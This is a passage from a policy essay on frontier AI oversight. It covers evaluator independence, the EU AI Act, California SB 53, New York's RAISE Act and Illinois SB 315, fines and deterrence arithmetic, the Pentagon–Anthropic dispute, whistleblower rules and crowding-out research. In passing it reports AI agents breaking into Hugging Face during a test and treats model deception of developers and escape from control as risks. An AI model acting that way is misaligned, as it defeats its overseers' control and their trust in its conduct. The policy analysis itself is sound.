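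Three terms best protect an unwelcome finding: the right to publish without a veto, categories of redaction agreed in advance, and the right to describe redactions. They remove the developer's discretion when it most wants to use it. Income from sources other than the developer also helps, because the evaluator can publish without fearing for its staff's salaries. However, all these protections apply only to what the evaluator has already managed to see.

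The developer still controls most of what comes before that. It chooses the evaluator, and it can decline to renew the agreement, narrow the subject of the next evaluation, shorten the list of approved staff or offer a lower tier of access, all without having to give an honest reason.

An evaluator that takes no money can still feel this pressure, and a conscientious one may feel it most. Suppose METR expects to do ten more reviews at a developer, each of which would uncover one serious flaw. If publishing a harsh report carries a 20 per cent chance of losing access, it would leave two of those flaws undiscovered on average. An evaluator that cares only about safety might therefore soften a criticism it considers less important than finding two flaws.

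Something like this may have happened already. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, although it stands by its conclusions. One reader commented beneath the report that METR had acknowledged in a footnote that companies could drop out silently, and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships.

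METR has also published criticism and kept its access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. A few months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest tier of access. Perhaps Anthropic valued the criticism, but dropping the best-known evaluator in the field straight after a bad review would also have looked terrible. A less famous evaluator wouldn't have that protection.

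Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't send its examiners home. Even so, examiners may not be fully independent, because they depend on superiors who may want to stay on good terms with the bank. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said she lost her job because of her performance, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding which account was true.

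The Gujarat rules would take more control away from the developer than anything in the agreements of late 2026. Under such rules, every frontier developer could pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, which would assign evaluators by lot and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, assignment would not be very random at first, and a developer would have to admit people it might not trust with its secrets. METR's arrangement at Anthropic suggests that narrow redactions and a team that can't share what it learns may be enough to protect those secrets.

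A simpler reform would borrow from Madison, who relied on permanent tenure to stop judges from depending on whoever appointed them. A developer could sign a five-year agreement with its evaluator that it could end early only if an outside arbitrator found that the evaluator had leaked information. The developer would still choose its evaluator, but it could no longer punish an unfavorable report by declining to renew the agreement a few months later.

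## What do present laws enforce, and what do they leave to good faith?

An evaluator can publish a warning, but only a government can fine a developer or order a model off the market. By the autumn of 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier developers. The three states require large developers to publish their own safety rules and can fine developers that break them. EU officials can also tell a developer that its rules are too weak.

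### Who writes the standard and who checks it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping people make weapons or escaping human control. The details are in a Code of Practice, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes as non-binding guidance from independent experts chosen by the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory writes its own safety framework and sends it, with a report on each model, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

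The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer is large if it trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments and the risks of using its own models internally. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law of its kind and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

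The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of California's text. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that New York's original bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's. Illinois also became the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

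California passed a second law in September 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations, but developers do not have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| Law | Who writes the safety standard | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Maximum penalty for a developer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Lawmakers set broad duties, experts wrote the Code, and each developer writes its framework | Developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026, or August 2027 for older models |
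| California SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Attorney General; no required auditor | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations propose methods; the state sets criteria for designating them | Developers that volunteer | Verification organisation | None | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | An office in the state's financial regulator; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2027 |
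| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | An auditor the developer hires; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Registration January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

Developers produce most of the evidence under all five laws and have some say over what counts as evidence. The three states require reports of "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report. A California Legislature analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed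 some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

Internal use is another weak point. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy analyst Dave Kasten observes that Anthropic was using Mythos internally about a month before the federal government knew of it. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer picks. In New York, the state office must agree to any other schedule. Three months is a long delay, because the developer's staff may already be using the model every day.

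### Where the laws mention good faith

Lawmakers in California and New York thought good faith would still be needed. Both legislatures included a finding in their statutes that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption protects neither a sincere but absurd claim about a model nor a plausible lie.

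Suppose a chief executive announces that his company's model can't help anyone attack the electricity grid, although one of the company's testers has found that it can. If he had read her email about it, he did not speak in good faith. If she kept quiet because she knew nobody wanted to hear it, the good-faith exemption may well protect him. The exemption therefore gives a dishonest leader a reason not to ask questions. A court could still decide that he was unreasonable not to ask, but it would need to see how the company worked.

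According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators added the exemption to SB 53 as a concession, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. There was a decent argument for the exemption, since nobody understands these models well and a strict rule would punish honest mistakes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* thinks that even the final rule will make companies avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but less of a danger for the report that a developer must publish with each new model, because a large developer has to summarise its risk assessments there.

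In the EU, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach, which protects honest and careful developers in much the same way. The Commission went further for companies that signed the Code. Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* explains that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith and give them time to implement the Code. A source told Euronews (2025) that signatories would not have to comply fully on 2 August 2025, when the legal duties began.

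A company could earn this presumption of good faith by signing the Code, which a dishonest company can do as easily as an honest one. But the Commission gave up little by offering it. The final Code had appeared only three weeks before the duties began, so hardly anyone could have complied in full, and the Commission could not fine these developers for another year. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice* reports that enforcement would start after one year for new models and after two for existing ones. The Commission would give up much more if the AI Office kept the presumption once it could impose fines.

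### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer's framework requires two days of testing for dangerous biological knowledge, and the developer tests for exactly two days. An auditor who checks adherence, meaning whether the developer followed its own framework, has to pass the developer. An auditor who checks adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough, might say that we learn almost nothing from two days of testing and that the test should last a month.

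Illinois requires an audit of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and public statements. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. But the auditor does not have to say whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, and the audit does not cover the separate duty to report incidents.

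The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may require her to read them on its premises and restrict her note-taking. The state gets the report with the developer's redactions, and the Attorney General would probably have to use his ordinary investigative powers to see the rest. Illinois prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits any payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

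A developer that must follow its own framework has a reason to write a vague one. If it promises to test for 30 days, stopping after 29 is a violation, but it may never violate a promise to test for "an appropriate period." A cautious company that makes specific commitments could therefore face more legal risk than a careless one. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

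In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when such a model could also act alone for long periods. OpenAI may have been sincere, but any developer with an ambiguous framework can choose an interpretation afterwards and say it was the intended one.

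A developer can also rewrite its framework, though California, New York and Illinois require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A pledge such as Anthropic's old promise to pause is therefore enforceable only until the company withdraws it.

Legislators have several times drafted requirements that safety measures be adequate, then dropped them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version has no such ban. An earlier version of California's SB 813 defined an audit to include assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to a State Assembly analysis. The final definition mentions only the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

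A draft federal bill would instead require every frontier developer to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft, called the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Transformer reports that the verification organisations would judge both whether a developer follows its framework and whether its measures are adequate. The draft did not oblige developers to act on the organisations' advice, though an aide to Trahan said that the bill they introduced would.

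Adequacy audits would transfer a lot of power to auditors. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a month of testing is enough, and a developer might pay a great deal to influence the answer. An adequacy audit relies less on the developer's good faith than an adherence audit does, but more on the auditor's. That seems a good trade if the developer doesn't choose the auditor, but doubtful otherwise.

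The bill's prospects were poor when it was a discussion draft in June. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition, Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, and several AI safety groups opposed it because it would override state laws on AI model development for three years. In the same week, OpenAI proposed a weaker alternative, in which federal evaluation of the most capable models would be compulsory but the evaluator would have no power to "approve or block deployments".

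EU law already lets the Commission judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The Commission can test a model itself, demand stronger safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It is less clear how often it will choose to use these powers. It has said that, for companies that signed the Code of Practice, enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Since the Code lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, a timid AI Office could end up checking only whether companies follow their own criteria.

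### When does a fine deter concealment?

In the invented release, a developer that cared only about money cheated because cheating paid on average. In general, the law deters concealment if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the developer is caught and fined, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from concealment.

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion and would gain $300 million by hiding a result and releasing its model on time. The maximum EU fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.2 billion. The gain is a quarter of that, so the fine deters concealment if the developer thinks it has more than a 25 per cent chance of paying it. It is hard to make the chance that high when only a few employees know about the result, but good audits might do it.

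A fine of $1 million can't deter the same developer, because even if it were certain to pay, it would keep $299 million of its $300 million gain. New York or Illinois would have to prove 101 separate violations before its fines exceeded that gain. If California, New York and Illinois each imposed the maximum fine for a first violation, the total would be $3 million.

The state laws could still work by triggering larger losses. Customers might leave a developer that a court had found to be lying, and people harmed by its model might sue. With these added, concealment is unprofitable if

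*p* × (*F* + *R*) + *q* × *L* > *G*

Here *R* is the business the developer loses when the public finds out about the concealment. *L* is the compensation it would owe after an accident, and *q* is the chance that the concealment leads to an accident for which a court makes the developer pay.

Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, which would bring a $1 million fine and $2 billion in lost business. The expected loss is about $200 million. A 1 per cent chance of owing $15 billion after an accident adds another $150 million. The total, about $350 million, is enough to deter a developer that would gain $300 million, but the fine accounts for only $100,000 of it.

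These losses are less reliable than a fine. Customers may not care about a hidden test result if the model writes good code, and those who do care gain nothing by switching to a rival that does the same. A company worth $50 billion can't pay compensation for $500 billion of damage. The people who decide to hide the result may also avoid the losses. An executive whose shares are worth $20 million more after the release could sell them and leave before the first lawsuit.

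SB 813 could affect these lawsuits. Early drafts would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, so a favourable audit could have been worth a lot of money to a dishonest developer. Under the final law, an auditor's use of a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. The threat of lawsuits therefore remains a stronger incentive than it would have been under those drafts, but developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit.

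### Officials who do not want to enforce

The chance of a fine depends on what officials do after they find a violation. If auditors would catch the developer with the $40 billion turnover 40 per cent of the time, the Commission has to impose the full fine in more than 62.5 per cent of the cases they catch to keep the overall chance of that fine above 25 per cent.

An official may decide not to enforce a law for good reasons, such as a small budget or weak evidence, and outsiders will struggle to tell this from a favour to the company. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53. Such a case is an unattractive use of his lawyers' time, because it could bring in at most $1 million and the company can afford to litigate for years.

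The federal government's conflicts of interest may grow. Transformer reported in June that senior officials had discussed buying stakes in major AI companies, and that ten members of the administration may together hold up to $43.8 million in SpaceX or xAI stock. If the government owned 10 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety scandal that cut the developer's value by a fifth would reduce the value of the government's stake by $20 billion. An official who wanted to protect that investment would have a strong reason to keep the scandal quiet, even if they had taken no bribe and broken no rule.

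It is too early to judge how the European Commission uses its power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, because that power took effect only in August 2026. Under other laws, the Commission has been willing to antagonize powerful people. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law over its advertising business, and Trump threatened trade measures in response. In December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and the United States then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the country.

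The EU has been more accommodating about the AI Act itself. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, as Euronews reported. A year later the EU postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies may have needed more time, since the technical standards were late. The delay doesn't affect the duties of frontier developers, but it gives them reason to hope that lobbying will work for them too.

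### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also use its powers against a company that has done nothing wrong. The best example so far is a contract dispute.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without any human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and it threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

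The government argued that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Officials said they had no plans for either use, and that existing law and military policy already dealt with both. They also said they could not depend in wartime on a supplier that might object to an operation or alter its model.

Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own. It thought surveillance law had not caught up with AI that can build a profile of almost anyone from data the government can legally buy. It also pointed out that officials had threatened both to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national defence and to blacklist it as a danger to national security.

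The Pentagon had good reason to find another supplier, and Anthropic accepted that it could. The blacklisting is much harder to defend, because ending the contract would have dealt with the worry about reliability. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her because they appeared designed to punish Anthropic. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. By June, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, which Transformer took as a sign that the fight was easing.

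Anthropic's refusal is some evidence of good faith, since the company risked far more than the contract to keep limits that nobody could have forced on it. The refusal also won admiration, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's US chart within days, but the company could hardly have counted on that.

The dispute matters for oversight because a vindictive government weakens deterrence. A fine deters cheating only if honesty makes the developer less likely to be punished. Suppose the developer that would gain $300 million by cheating faces a 30 per cent chance of a $1.2 billion penalty if it does. The expected penalty is $360 million, which would normally deter it. But if the government dislikes the company and would find a reason to punish it 20 per cent of the time even if it were honest, cheating adds only 10 percentage points to the risk, or $120 million on average. That is less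 than the gain, so a selfish developer would cheat.

A developer that expects such treatment will also hesitate to report candidly to officials, who could use the reports against it in an unrelated dispute. So people who want strong discretionary powers over developers have to consider who will hold those powers after the next election.

The state laws offer little protection against a federal government that acts in bad faith. California, Illinois and New York all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon and a developer agreed on a dangerous use, California could probably do nothing about it.

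### More enforcers

When an official is unwilling to act, one response is to give somebody else the power to do so. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, justified it on these grounds in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, saying that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling". Party loyalty doesn't always stop other officials from acting. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in 2026 while a Republican president was promising not to slow the industry down.

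European privacy law provides a clearer case. Ireland's regulator supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. When it examined Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, it proposed ordering a halt but not imposing a fine. Regulators from other EU countries objected, the board on which they all sit overruled Ireland, and in 2023 Meta was fined €1.2 billion. The other regulators could challenge Ireland's proposal without proving that its regulator had been captured by the companies it supervised.

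Adding enforcers also raises the chance that one of them will act in bad faith. Suppose three officials can each act alone, and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of pursuing a real violation and a 10 per cent chance of pursuing a grudge. With three officials instead of one, the chance that at least one pursues the real violation rises from 40 to about 78 per cent, and the chance that at least one pursues a grudge rises from 10 to about 27 per cent. Companies can fairly complain about this, and it is one of the better arguments for a single federal law. But such a law would leave the whole country dependent on one enforcer. SB 53 contains a compromise for incident reports. California can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, but breaking the federal rule then counts as a violation of California's law, so the state can still sue.

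Courts are the usual protection against an official who acts on a grudge. A state attorney general has to persuade a judge before a developer pays any of the million-dollar penalties in the three state laws, though agencies in Illinois and New York can penalise a developer on their own for failing to register properly. Anthropic won its first ruling within a month of the blacklisting. Courts are slower and more deferential when a government invokes national security, as the setback in April suggests. They also do little about an official who fails to act, because American judges rarely order an agency to bring a case.

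Private lawsuits can fill some of that gap. Plaintiffs want compensation, so lawsuits work even if every official is lazy or corrupt. They can also bring out internal documents. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI without needing a regulator's permission. Their suit concerned ChatGPT's conversations with him and alleged that the company had rushed the model's safety testing.

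New York and Illinois state that their frontier AI laws create no private right to sue, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's. People can still sue under older laws, but usually only after a model has harmed them. If a company hides a test result that hasn't yet led to harm, there is no obvious plaintiff. Many private cases also end in confidential settlements, which suit plaintiffs who care only about their own interests and companies that want secrecy.

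Under the US False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered, now up to 30 per cent. Its sponsor, Senator Jacob Howard, called this "setting a rogue to catch a rogue". Legislators could let employees sue in the same way over concealed test results. With a maximum fine of $1 million, though, the reward would be at most $300,000, and few well-paid engineers would end their careers for that. A 30 per cent share of a $1.2 billion fine would be $360 million, which might tempt people to invent violations. The government can also have such cases dismissed, so the method would still be partly vulnerable to an official determined to protect a company.

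### What employees may report, and to whom

California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the act, or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, but her motives don't matter. The law protects her even if she makes the report to get revenge on her manager.

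Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for employees who believe in good faith that something is wrong. The company must give the reporting employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This is a sensible precaution against a dishonest leader, although in a small team the leader may guess who wrote the report.

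The protection is strong in court. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case goes on, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence. These rules remove some of the advantage an employer usually has from controlling the records and being able to wait longer for a verdict.

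The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers shows where SB 53's protection might end. If Tomek Korbak gave his warnings about monitoring to his managers, and had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic danger, the law may protect them. OpenAI would then need strong evidence for its claim that it dismissed him over sensitive information. But the law's list of recipients does not include METR or journalists. An engineer who tells an outside evaluator about a deleted test result would have to rely on other laws or on her company's permission.

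SB 53's special whistleblower protection also covers only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who sees a damning email has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the California Legislature's records, legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, even though outside contractors do some of the testing.

Illinois has a similar ban on retaliation but attaches no remedy to it, so a dismissed employee would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law already protects workers, including many contractors, who report a substantial danger to public safety. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026, and they can send information directly to the AI Office through an anonymous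 channel.

Whistleblower laws make it less risky for an employee to speak honestly, but one who wins her case may still find that no other developer will hire her. Someone who cares only about her career will usually stay quiet, so these laws work best for people who already want to speak.

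## Do rules written for bad actors drive out good faith?

If strict rules weakened employees' desire to speak up, a government could learn less even as it added more checks. Economists call it crowding out when people become less willing to act well because someone controls, fines or pays them.

### Frey's argument

Bruno Frey's *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) is a reply to Hume's maxim about knaves. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, give a fuller version, which goes roughly like this:

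1. Many people obey the law partly because they think they should. Fear of audits and fines can't explain why the Swiss and the Americans pay as much tax as they do.
2. People lose some of this motive when a control seems to take a decision out of their hands, or to deny that they meant well in the first place.
3. A constitution for knaves controls everybody, so it also weakens this motive in honest people.
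4. No government can catch every breach, so it still needs willing obedience. A strict law that destroys willing obedience may therefore get less obedience overall than a milder one.

Whether a strict rule helps depends on how many people it affects and which dangers it covers. Suppose that 90 of a company's 100 testers report every worrying result, and the other 10 report nothing. A new rule listing the results that testers must report makes 8 of the 10 report those results, but 12 of the 90 resent it and stop reporting anything that isn't on the list. The rule helps if the list covers most of the dangers, but does harm if nobody thought to list the worst one.

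Frey still wants laws strict enough to deter people who would exploit the system. He thinks these laws should also convey trust, and that citizens keep more civic virtue if they can take part in decisions through referendums.

Frey and colleagues compare the 26 Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the third of cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers hid was 7.7 percentage points below the average, after allowing for tax rates, audits and several other differences. This supports the claim about participation, though the cantons may differ in unmeasured ways. The finding is much weaker evidence that strict rules do harm. More frequent audits were also associated with less hidden income, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

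Their comparison between countries is less convincing. They count the United States among the countries with trusting tax systems and say that distrusting systems deduct tax directly from people's income, but American employers deduct tax from wages. The US tax authority estimates that people fail to report about 1 per cent of income that someone else reports and withholds tax on, and about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports. Different people earn the two kinds of income, but a gap that large suggests that outside checks matter a great deal.

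### Using less virtue or using it up

A lock on a hospital's medicine cupboard lets the hospital rely less on its nurses' honesty, but it doesn't necessarily make the nurses less honest. In *Economizing on virtue*, Brennan and Hamlin (1995) examine both the claim that some institutions economise on virtue and the common belief that relying on such institutions undermines virtue. If that belief is right, we should expect the lock to make nurses behave worse in work it doesn't control, for example by taking less care over their notes.

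Frey and colleagues predict that crowding out will spread to areas the rule doesn't touch. But the only evidence they cite is that voting, charitable giving and other kinds of cooperation have tended to change together in the United States, which could have many causes.

A rule that relies less on people's good faith can also free them to use it elsewhere. If a computer records every test, conscientious staff can spend less time watching for missing results and more time thinking about what to test. Lax rules may also erode good faith, because honest employees notice when colleagues who cheat get promoted.

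### Late parents in Haifa

The most famous evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how often parents collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (just under $3) per child when parents arrived ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they dropped it.

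| Late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Many people conclude that the fine replaced a duty with a price. Parents who had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher could now buy the extra time for about what a babysitter earned in half an hour. The guilt apparently didn't return when the fine ended.

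Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise another explanation. The parents' contract set no penalty for lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would expel their child if they were late too often. Once the centre introduced a small fine, they concluded that the fine was the worst that could happen. A completely selfish parent would also come late more often after learning this, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's conscience weakened. This explanation is still worrying for American state AI laws, because a developer can learn from a $1 million maximum fine how little it has to fear from the state.

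The result doesn't hold everywhere. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) described a similar day-care centre to people recruited online. In their initial results, people expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral concerns about lateness didn't shift as the popular explanation predicts. But people may not know how they would behave in practice.

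In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine parents who picked up their children late. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at its 32 centres fell from about 159 a month to 96. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Consultation may have preserved the parents' sense of duty, as Frey would expect. But selfish parents would also have responded to the threat of exclusion, and the town introduced all these measures at once, so we can't tell which of them worked.

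### Minimum requirements

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested crowding out more directly. An agent started with 120 points and could give some to a principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum gift or leave the choice free.

When the principal could require a minimum of 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if the principal left them free and about 12 if the principal imposed the minimum. Most agents gave less under control, and most of those agents saw it as a sign of distrust. When the minimum was 20, agents gave about 27 if left free and about 25 if controlled, because the higher minimum forced selfish agents to give more, which made up for most of what the others held back. The principal therefore did worst by imposing a weak requirement.

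In another version, the game's rules, not the principal, set the minimum, and agents did not hold back in the same way. They seem to have resented the principal's decision to distrust them more than the minimum itself. If so, a law that applies to every large developer should cause less resentment than an official who singles one out.

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the original experiment's two lower minimums four times with 476 people. They largely confirmed that control causes crowding out, but the effect was usually too small to make control significantly less effective. Crowding out looks real in this setting, but the original experiment probably exaggerated it.

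### When incentives strengthen good motives

Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012). They found that incentives often weakened moral or generous motives and, seemingly less often, strengthened them. They suggest that an incentive may change people's motives by revealing what the person who set it thinks of others, indicating what kind of behaviour is appropriate, making people feel controlled, or gradually changing what they learn to value.

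People therefore respond to the purpose they see behind an incentive as well as to its size. Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, and use of the bags fell by about 90 per cent. Bowles contrasts this with the fines in Haifa, where nobody gave parents a moral reason for the charge. *The Devil is in the Details* (Kranton, 2017) summarises Bowles as concluding that policymakers who attend to these effects can make incentives and social norms support each other.

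Strict enforcement can provoke even people who agree with its purpose. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, surveyed 3,306 Germans about policies to promote carbon-neutral living. Enforced restrictions drew strong negative reactions, even from people who would have adopted greener habits voluntarily. The survey measured attitudes, not what people would do under a real ban. Bowles told Mother Jones (2026) that mandates can sometimes get a society past a tipping point, "but they come with costs".

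Moderate enforcement of a rule may be worse than strong or weak enforcement. Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck found in a laboratory experiment that people kept contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was moderate. In their model, people who have little legal protection deal only with partners they trust, so honesty is profitable. Strong enforcement makes cheating unprofitable. Moderate enforcement gives people enough protection to deal with strangers, but not enough to stop the strangers from cheating them.

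### From a three-dollar fine to a company

These experiments are weak evidence of how a chief executive would behave with $300 million at stake. Parents in Haifa could feel bad about a tired teacher, but a company has no conscience for a fine to weaken, and its lawyers probably treat fines as prices already. When the gain from cheating is that large, a leader with a little goodwill may well act the same as a leader with none.

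The experiments are more relevant to the company's staff. A tester who spends her evening on an odd result that no rule requires her to investigate is in much the same position as one of Kosfeld and Falk's agents, since she gives up something small for someone else's benefit. If a manager starts checking how many tests she completes each day, she might stop doing this extra work. But her career, her colleagues and her fear of a disaster also influence her, and an hour-long game leaves these out. It also can't show what ten years of strict rules would do to a profession.

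The pollution audits in Gujarat are closer to AI oversight because they involved real firms and professional auditors. Random assignment and repeat measurements made those auditors much more honest. But they had been so dishonest under the old rules that there was little good faith to crowd out.

### Audits that check paperwork

A rule can redirect people's effort even if it doesn't change their motives. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often become "rituals of verification". An auditor who can't judge a surgeon's or a scientist's work directly will instead examine the organisation's system for controlling that work, so the organisation learns to produce records that suit the auditor. Some organisations keep this paperwork separate from the real work, which carries on as before, while in others staff change the work to make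 it easier to audit.

An auditor might check that a senior employee at an AI company had signed a form for each of 40 tests. The company could pass even if all 40 tests were useless. Worse, it might drop an open-ended investigation because the results wouldn't fit on the form.

Power based his argument mostly on examples from Britain, so it doesn't show how often audits go wrong in this way. The problem is worst where the auditor can't check the work directly. An AI evaluator can check more than paperwork by rerunning a dangerous-capability test, but she can't check every judgement behind a release this way.

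In *A Question of Trust* (2002), based on her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly argued that the targets and reporting requirements British governments had imposed on professionals could damage the trustworthiness they were meant to secure. A doctor who has to satisfy a regulator may practise defensively and spend less time on patients. People may also write evasively if they know that everything they write will become public. O'Neill wanted "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain their work to independent people who know enough to judge it.

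Evidence from hospital targets in England supports both O'Neill and her critics. In the early 2000s, the government published hospitals' results and threatened the jobs of managers who missed targets. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) found that some ambulance services reported suspiciously many responses just inside the eight-minute target, which suggests that the pressure encouraged people to manipulate the figures. But Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) found that long waits for planned treatment fell in England compared with Scotland, which had no such regime.

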